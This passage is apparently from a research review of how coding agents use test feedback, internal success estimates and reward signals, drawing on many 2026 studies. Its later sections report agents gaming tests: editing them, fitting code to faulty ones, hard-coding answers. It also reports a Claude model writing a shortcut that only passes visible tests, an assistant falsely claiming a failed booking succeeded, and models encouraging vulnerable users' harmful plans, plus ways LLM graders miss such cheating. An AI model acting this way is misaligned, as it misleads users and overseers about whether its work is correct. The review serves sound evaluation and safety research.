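| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |

An ideal user of evidence never does worse on average with an extra signal, because it can ignore the signal. The repair agent, however, did worse with poor tests than with none. It could submit a fix that failed the visible test if it thought the test was wrong, but the setup automatically submitted any fix that passed, so the agent was only partly responsible for relying on bad tests.

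Training both agents raised the share of bugs fixed by 11.4 points, to 72.6%. The trained repair agent fixed 68.3% of bugs without any tests, so most of the improvement came from better repair, and the tests added the remaining 4.3 points. The full system also used more computation than the original agent.

Feedback adds little when the agent would have got the answer right without it. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared coding agents with and without the ability to execute code. Claude Code fixed 64% of bugs with execution and 63% without it, and used 56% fewer tokens when it could not execute code. The average difference across the commercial agents was 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. This resembles the lever example, in which an agent with a good initial guess should ignore the lamp. It could also mean that the agents chose uninformative tests, since the paper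 notes that the tests agents run differ from those that decide whether a fix is correct.

Tests can give an agent useful information besides whether its code passes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests for the same software, with the tests for earlier requests either visible or hidden. The tests for the current request were always hidden. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the work when they could see the earlier tests. Running these tests showed the agents when a change broke something. The test files also contained names and conventions that the next request assumed, which an agent can learn by reading the files without running them.

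Agents also overlook feedback they did not expect. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied environments that contained complete solutions to the tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On a set of app-based tasks, agents found documentation of a command that returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. The paper identifies training data as one of three factors in this behavior, along with the available tools and the amount of computation at test time. The results suggest that agents learn to look for the kinds of information they expect, rather than treating everything in the context as possible evidence about how to succeed.

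### Learning from feedback by self-distillation

Several methods from 2026 use feedback to create a teacher. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, sees extra information such as an error report, and another copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, report that models learn faster this way than with GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier for the bug-fixing agent. Self-distillation can do worse than GRPO on weaker models, which are less able to use their context, and it may teach nothing if the feedback is uninformative or misleading.

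Detailed feedback does not always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model learned to write GPU programs. Self-distillation scored 26.3% when the teacher was given execution feedback and 30.4% when it was given only the prompt. The teacher was not given the program that produced the feedback, and this may have made error traces hard to use.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces LEAF, a method that combines repeated attempts with self-distillation. The model makes 20 or more attempts at each problem. Before most of them, it sees its previous answer, whether that answer was right, and any further feedback. Every five attempts it starts afresh to avoid getting stuck on one approach. Its weights do not change during this phase.

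| | RLEF | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Results of visible tests | Test results and a verdict for code; only a verdict for mathematics and science |
| Reward | Visible and hidden tests | The same tests or answer check as the feedback |
| What changes the weights | PPO, using the reward | Self-distillation from attempts that succeeded |
| What the training improves | Revising with feedback | Answering without feedback |

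When Chen and colleagues collected coding attempts for LEAF's training, they used all the available tests for both feedback and reward, so the model faced no hidden tests like those in RLEF. In their experiments on exploration alone, they held some tests back to measure success.

Putting feedback in the context reduced the share of wrong answers that the model repeated on the next attempt from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over two models and three sets of problems. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, corrected 54.6% of its wrong answers to basic programming problems with feedback and 16.7% without. On mathematics, where the feedback was only a verdict, it corrected 29.5% with feedback and 19.8% without. The larger gain on code is consistent with detailed feedback being more useful than a verdict, although the tasks differ in other ways too. Because the weights were frozen, the models must already have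 been able to use feedback, unlike the Llama models before RLEF.

Chen and colleagues took contexts that had led to correct answers and replaced the feedback in them with different feedback. On harder programming problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 69.3%, but Olmo-3-7B's fell by less than 2 points. On mathematics problems, they changed "correct" to "incorrect" or the reverse, and each model's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Many of these contexts probably already contained a correct answer, which the model could repeat regardless of the verdict.

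The distillation phase uses two copies of the model. The student answers given only the problem, and the teacher scores the same answer given a successful context as well. The update moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Without feedback, average accuracy on new problems rose from 59.4% to 64.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.9% to 63.0% for Olmo-3-7B. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up correct answers from the same attempts lowered both averages, so the gains did not come just from collecting correct answers.

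Chen and colleagues also measured how distillation affected the models' use of feedback on the training problems. Olmo-3-7B's rate of correcting wrong answers to science questions rose from 28.7% to 50.8%, while Qwen3-8B's rate of correcting its programs fell from 26.3% to 14.4%. Qwen3-8B also solved more problems from a fresh start, so the errors left for it to correct may have been harder.

### Evidence or goal

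RLEF shows that a reward not shown to the model can teach it to act on the content of feedback, and LEAF shows that newer models may do so before any such training. The model uses an error report as evidence in the sense that the report changes what it writes next in a way that makes success more likely.

As with the lamp, an agent whose goal was the visible signal itself would behave in much the same way, and would also do worse with random reports. But an agent that cared about the hidden tests might keep checking edge cases after its program had passed the only visible test. RLEF's stopping rule hides this difference because it ends the episode once the program passes that test.

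Gehring and colleagues kept the hidden tests separate partly because the reports on the visible tests include expected outputs, which a model could copy into its next program. Such a program would pass the visible tests, fail the hidden ones and earn −1. Training therefore discourages this shortcut, but it does not discourage the goal of passing visible tests when honest work passes both sets.

LEAF's training data contains no such pressure on code, because feedback and reward come from the same tests. In ExecCritic, the repair agent's reward depends on passing both the visible test and the hidden ones, so training rewards some pursuit of the visible signal. An experiment can tell the two kinds of agent apart only if the visible and hidden tests disagree, as they do when an agent overfits to the visible ones, and the agent can still choose which to satisfy.

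## Whether the model keeps an internal estimate of its success

An agent that never sees its reward could still estimate, as it works, how likely it is to earn one. Such an estimate is easy to confuse with a value function or a belief state.

A value function predicts the reward still to come. With an outcome reward R, its value after a history s is V(s) = E[R | s]. PPO, the algorithm behind RLEF, uses a second network as its value function. A belief state estimates hidden facts, such as which lever is better or what the hidden tests check. A success estimate that the policy acts on must be inside the policy, predict the reward and change what the agent does next. A model could have all three without representing the grader that produces the score.

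The two-lever problem shows how a belief state differs from a success estimate. For an agent that sees its reward, the second pull has an expected reward of 0.82 whether or not the first was rewarded, but the agent should stay with the same lever after a reward and switch after no reward. An agent that knew only the 0.82 would not know which lever to pull. A success estimate is more useful for deciding whether to carry on, start again or submit.

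We would learn little about the policy from even an accurate value function, and in practice the function may not be accurate. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that the value networks in standard methods such as PPO end up predicting little more than a coarse average over a group of attempts. GRPO has no value network. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the value network with a small predictor that uses the policy's internal states to forecast the expected score for a prompt. Those states must therefore contain information about the policy's chances of success, but in this method the training algorithm, rather than the policy, uses that information.

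### Belief states in meta-RL agents

In RL², the value function and the policy are not fully separate, because both are layers on top of the same recurrent network. Learning to predict reward therefore shapes the memory that the policy uses. Developers discard the value layer after training, as Alver and Precup note, but its effect on the memory remains.

Alver and Precup inferred from behaviour that this memory holds a belief about the task. Other researchers have compared the memory itself with the correct belief, on tasks simple enough that this belief can be calculated, using a method described in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). One small network learns to translate the agent's hidden state into the correct belief state, and another learns the reverse. The researchers measure the error of each translation and how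 much the return changes when the output comes from a translated state instead of the original. The change in return tests more than whether the belief can be decoded, since a hidden state could contain a belief that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that trained agents behave almost exactly like ideal ones, and that the ideal agent's computations can approximately simulate those of the trained agents. The 2025 paper found a closer match on a lever problem when it added modules that learn to make predictions than when it trained on reward alone.

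Meta-training created these belief states, because the networks started with no knowledge of the tasks. Language models are trained extensively on prediction before RL, so anything researchers find inside them could have formed before RL began.

### Predicting success from activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether an answer is correct. They usually report its performance as AUROC (also called AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

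In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded two open models in 22,714 runs on 1,231 coding tasks. They tested each version of the code outside the run, then trained probes to predict the results. The best probe for whether the current code passed every test reached an AUC of 0.83 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 on Laguna-XS.2. Probes for full or partial correctness had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.78 when applied to a different benchmark without retraining.

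Silva and colleagues also predicted the state of the code many steps ahead. On Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for full correctness started at 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other, and fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead. They describe their results as evidence of what the model represents and leave open whether the agent uses that information. Part of the signal may come from test reports that the agent had already read.

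Other probes predict how a whole attempt will end. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted failure in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, with an AUC of 0.86 after one round. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict success before the model has written anything. The signal becomes harder to extract when the model reasons at length. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and a more flexible one reached 0.76.

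### Is the probe measuring the attempt or the task?

A probe can score well simply by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two bugs that an agent attempted ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other only once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it cannot tell a good attempt at either bug from a bad one. The pooled score is a weighted average:

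A_pooled = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

Here A_within compares successes and failures by the same model on the same task, A_cross compares all other pairs, and w is the share of same-model, same-task pairs. In the paper's data, w was below 0.0007, so the pooled score contained almost no information about individual attempts.

| Basis of the prediction | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC, same task only |
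|---|---|---|
| The failure rate for that model and task (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The agent's behaviour over its first 10 turns (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Activations four tokens into a reasoning trace (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |

The last row comes from *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), which reconstructed a published result about early prediction and then compared attempts at the same problem. In a separate test on mathematics, adding early internal signals to a description of the problem raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

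Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained probes on the runs that Silva and colleagues had recorded, using activations from the first ten turns to predict the final outcome. Among runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2, although the same activations could identify the repository almost perfectly. The earlier probes predicted whether the current code was correct, which can change during a run, so these results do not refute the earlier finding. But the earlier figures pool different tasks, so task difficulty may account for some of the 0.83.

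Information about the individual attempt seems to build up as the model works. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on completed solutions to mathematics problems and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. On the 18 problems for which that model produced both right and wrong solutions, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. The difference was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model and absent in a model distilled from the RL-trained DeepSeek-R1, though the distilled model had few problems with mixed results.

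### From decoding to steering

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use their error signal to improve the answers. They subtracted it from the activations, used it to choose among several solutions and to decide when to ask for a revision, and copied activations from correct solutions into new ones. Subtracting it raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and the other methods did no better than simple alternatives such as a majority vote. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

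That conclusion is too broad when applied to a success estimate. A model could detect that its answer is probably wrong and change its approach without being able to find the right answer, so accuracy is a poor test of whether the signal affects behaviour. Blending in activations from another solution cut the smaller model's accuracy to zero, which suggests that the procedure disrupted much more than an error signal.

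Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a secret criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activations before the dash from those after it, using a paragraph written once the player had discovered the criterion. No feedback arrives in the middle of a paragraph, so the resulting direction reflects approval that is predictable but has not yet been given. On criteria not used to construct it, the direction distinguished text before the key word or symbol from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

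The direction was also informative on tasks without a visible score. On competition mathematics, activations lay further along it when the model called its own answer correct, and shifted the other way just before the model backtracked. Steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, showed that the link is causal. Steering towards high value made Qwen3-8B more likely to approve a partial solution and less likely to backtrack, and steering towards low value did the opposite. On programming problems, steering towards high value led to shorter code with fewer comments.

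Qwen3-8B therefore has something close to a success estimate that affects its behavior, although the experiments concern confidence more than accuracy. The direction separated correct code from shuffled code better than from code with logical bugs. It also does not seem to measure the model's preferences, since raising the value of one item in a user's list did not make the model choose that item more often.

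Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) intervened more drastically in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, setting 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. They chose neurons from which a probe could predict the model's success. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Factual recall barely changed in the one layer where they tested it, and removing random neurons instead had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Damaging any part of the model that reasoning relies on would also lower the score, even if that part held no estimate of success.

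### Did reinforcement learning create the estimate?

Some of the machinery is present before RL. Classical RL algorithms learn from the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple RL problems in its context. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features, and found features that closely matched temporal difference (TD) errors. Intervening on these features showed that the model used them to compute TD errors and the values of actions. The model had learned to do this from predicting the next token. But it could read its rewards in these problems, as an RL² agent can, so the experiment does not show that a model computes such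 errors from a compiler message.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several models with RL in a maze whose content had no positive or negative associations. They extracted one direction for rewarded runs and another for punished runs, then tested both on unrelated tasks. The punishment direction promoted words about failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it produced negative self-reports. They conclude that RL used a representation already in the base model, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

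Later training can still change what the estimate responds to. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. When 20 of these models had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did under steering, so training had changed their confidence on tasks where the word was irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether the value direction comes from pretraining.

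### Desperation and failing tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) links an internal representation to what an agent does when its tests keep failing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and extracted a direction, or vector, for each emotion.

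They then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, and spiked as the model considered cheating. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The vector fell once the tests passed.

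Across a set of similar tasks, steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. Suppressing "calm" produced cheating with visible outbursts, but strengthening "desperate" sometimes produced cheating with reasoning that appeared composed and methodical, so a developer who looked only at the text could miss the vector's influence.

According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training shapes when they activate. The experiments leave open two explanations for the cheating. The vector may carry an estimate that honest work is failing, which makes a shortcut more attractive. Or the model may have learned from human writing that desperate people cut corners, in which case steering brings out that association without any estimate of success.

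The vectors also mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next output, and do not keep a lasting record of Claude's state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to Anthropic's term "functional emotions" on related grounds. In animals, emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations change its output without that wider reorganisation. A coding agent whose vector rises after each failure may be reacting afresh to the failures in its context, without carrying a running estimate from step to step.

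In the list-summing task, the vector's activation fell when the visible tests passed, even though the new function was wrong for most lists and the original, slower one had been correct. Whatever the vector represents, in that run it tracked the test results rather than whether the code was correct.

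## When the visible signal becomes the target

In the list-summing task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first used the test results as evidence that its function was too slow. Once it turned to a shortcut, it was trying to make the tests pass. The test reports look the same in both cases, and whether the switch increases the reward depends on which tests determine it.

### When fitting the tests pays

Suppose a coding agent can either attempt an honest fix or write a patch fitted to the visible tests. The honest fix passes all the tests, visible and hidden, with probability q, and passes the visible tests with probability v. Since passing all the tests includes passing the visible ones, v is at least as large as q. The fitted patch always passes the visible tests and passes the hidden ones with probability h. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

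| Tests that set the reward | Expected reward of the honest fix | Expected reward of the fitted patch | The patch pays better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden | q | h | h > q |
| Visible only | v | 1 | v < 1 |

If only the visible tests count, a patch written just to pass them never earns less reward than an honest fix, and it earns more on average unless the honest fix is certain to pass. Hidden tests can reverse this, which is why RLEF held some tests back. For example, if the honest fix has a 40% chance of passing all the tests and the other patch has a 5% chance, the honest fix earns eight times as much reward on average.

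Hidden tests protect less well against fitted patches on hard tasks. If q drops to 0.02 and h stays at 0.05, the fitted patch again has the higher expected reward. Comparing attempts within a group then magnifies a rare success. If one fitted patch passes by luck and the other nine attempts at the bug fail, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of 3, about twice what it would get if three of the ten passed.

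Feedback can also make the patch the better option partway through an episode. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that its approach can work, and that each try at a workable approach passes half the time. Its first try passes with probability 0.25. After three failures, the probability that the approach is workable has dropped to 0.11, and the next try passes with probability 0.056. A patch with h = 0.1, which was the worse option at the start, is now the better one. So an agent that updates correctly on its feedback can still end up with a reason to cheat.

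Training can favour the patch even if the agent doesn't work any of this out or see its reward. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes one kind of training task for a commercial coding agent, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the existing tests determine the reward. Cursor found that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking as the model becomes more capable.

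Researchers can measure the effect by training on a weak check and auditing with a strong one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this with four open models on competitive programming problems. The reward comes from a leaky evaluator plus a small format bonus, and a strict evaluator runs on the same programs without affecting training. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the score comes from exploiting the leak.

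### How much a pass tells the user

When training favours fitted patches, a pass becomes weaker evidence of correct work. Suppose 30% of an agent's solutions are correct and all of these pass the tests, while 20% of the wrong ones pass too. The chance that a passing solution is correct is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.44 = 68%

Now suppose training raises the share of wrong solutions that pass from 20% to 80%, and the agent gets no better at the task. The chance becomes

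0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.30 / 0.86 = 35%

The pass rate has almost doubled, from 44% to 86%, but the number of correct solutions has not increased. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the agent was improving rapidly. If every wrong solution passed, the chance that a passing solution was correct would be 30%, the same as without any test. This loss of information mainly affects people who read the test report, because an agent that deliberately fitted a patch to the test may already have information showing that the pass means little.

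Tests can be weak evidence even when the agent has never seen them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs, hides its grading tests from the agent. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stronger tests for about half of these bugs. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from 30 leading agents, 19.78% failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. One bug in the Django web framework required the fix to convert passwords to text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

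The stronger tests may also be wrong in places, although Yu and colleagues loosened tests that rejected valid alternative fixes. An earlier audit, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) re-examines, shows how hard it is to settle such cases. Of 877 patches that had passed, the auditors found 68 to be wrong by running all the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out. Using newly generated tests, they found suspicious differences from the reference fix in 260. They checked 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

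Human reviewers often reject code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three benchmark projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Some rejections concerned style rather than correctness. METR also notes that the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would.

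### Hidden tests that reject correct work

Hidden tests can also reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 problems, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never names, so a correct fix that used a different name failed.

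These problems were hard for a strong model, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checked all 500 tasks for overspecified tests. It flagged 13% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes and 58% of those rated at over an hour. Among the tasks rated at over an hour, 30 leading submissions solved an average of 16% of the flagged ones and 68% of the others.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

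These audits concern benchmarks, but developers often build training tasks from similar material, and the flaws would affect training in different ways. A test with low coverage raises h because more wrong patches pass. An overspecified test lowers q. It may also reject the fitted patch, so it does not necessarily favor fitting, but it rewards attempts that happen to guess what the test's author had in mind. Hiding the tests is therefore only a partial remedy, because they must also accept correct work and reject incorrect work. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to check this.

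### Passing visible tests on large projects

*SpecBench* compares visible and hidden tests on the same project. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test uses all three in a single query. The specification already requires everything in the hidden tests. The measure is

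Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden results was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods of organising its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common on large projects. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

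Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That is too broad, because an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would also have a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that part of the gap reflects ability. Other cases are almost certainly reward hacking, such as an agent that was asked to write a compiler and produced 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

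### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) checks whether an agent follows the tests or the task by altering the tests of existing coding problems so that no correct solution can pass. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts another. Each version contains 349 repository bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. The prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the specification, so any pass counts as cheating.

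GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off self-contained problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repository bugs, and o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected or circumvented them. These rates contain some error. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later found that the alterations had broken the test files for 54 of the one-off repository tasks and 66 of the conflicting ones, and it excluded those tasks.

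Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Almost no passes | Lower scores on the original, solvable tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Prevents passing by editing tests | Agents can still fit their code to the tests |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
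| Use a stricter prompt | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on self-contained problems | Only from 66% to 54% on repository bugs |

Hiding the tests has the largest effect because agents can't fit code to results they never see, so the low rate is weak evidence of what they would do if they could see them. It also lowers scores on solvable tasks because it removes information that helps honest work. Read-only tests keep that information available. Training would probably work best with some tests visible as evidence and others hidden to set the reward.

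In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. In one task, the function had to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the models to follow the specification, and added that the task "is accepted when all tests pass". Each model made 120 attempts.

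| Model | Attempts with cheating | Of these, attempts in which it edited the tests | Cheating attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 9 of 78 | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 18 of 83 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0 of 83 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 0 of 103 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 | 0% |

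Only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts involved editing a test, so locking the test files would have blocked about 6% of them. In the rest, the models changed their own code to satisfy the faulty test. The models rarely cheated by mistake, since their reasoning showed that they had recognised the conflict in 97% of all the cheating attempts.

None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts after an added instruction told them that the specification took priority over the tests, and that they could leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. Models with a fixed goal of passing the tests should have kept cheating, so these models may have cheated earlier because they thought the user wanted the faulty test to pass. But the instruction also changed what the user would accept, so a model that aims for whatever it expects to be accepted would have stopped cheating too. The tasks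 were also small, with one obvious contradiction each, and a strict prompt had helped far less on the repository bugs in *ImpossibleBench*.

Both experiments give some support to the idea that failure makes models more likely to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repository bugs from 33% to 38%. When Ozer and Nti told some models that they had already failed repeatedly, cheating among the first three models that cheated rose from 68% to 86%. A threat of shutdown had no such effect. This comparison was exploratory, and the planned test, which pooled both kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

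The evidence on whether agents cheat more on harder tasks is mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on incidents at AI companies and METR's own evaluations, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Some researchers call a related pattern apparent-success-seeking. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a shortcut in a complicated codebase still requires the agent to understand the code. Difficulty can therefore make both shortcuts and honest fixes less likely to work.

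### Graders that read the work

A grader that reads the code can catch cheating in a patch that passes every test. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in the records of agents' attempts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on self-contained problems, but on repository bugs Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case that Claude Opus 4 missed, the agent's code contradicted its task, and the agent justified the code as a way to stay compatible with older versions.

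Suppose such a grader catches a fitted patch with probability d, gives it a reward of 0, and never flags an honest fix. If the visible tests otherwise set the reward, the patch's average reward falls from 1 to 1 − d. With d at 0.6, the patch still gets a higher average reward than an honest fix that passes less than 40% of the time. Training would also favour the kinds of patch that the grader misses, so d would probably fall over time.

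Telling agents that someone will review their work is less reliable than actually reviewing it. When Ozer and Nti added a note that a human auditor would review every file change, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%. The other three models that cheated did so about as often as before.

### Training on user approval

In a conversation, the visible signal is often the user's reply, and developers can use that reply, or a thumbs-up, as the reward. Human feedback is still central to training assistants, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), but most preference data captures what people like in the short term. A user may also know less than the assistant about what happened, so the assistant can win approval for work that failed.

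*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this in simulation by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on positive and negative ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The error message was accurate, but only the assistant saw it, so the reward depended on what the user believed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the problem, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

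In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans, and only some rewarded the assistant for giving it. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encourage their plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard safety evaluations, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering out problematic conversations with another model helped more, although in some cases the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation. The model was small and the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training on approval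 can produce, but not how often this happens in practice.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models in production, describes related problems with real users. The developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Both predictions correlated well with the developers' existing measure of quality, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor also gave higher scores to flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. As in the calculation with 68% and 35%, a signal that correlates well with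 quality before training may stop doing so once training rewards it.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method that trains a reward model to predict positive reactions from real users. Its developers measured an improvement in live use, but they also found pressure towards reward hacking, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety. The 2026 paper proposes predicting several specific user behaviours instead of one overall reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise it.

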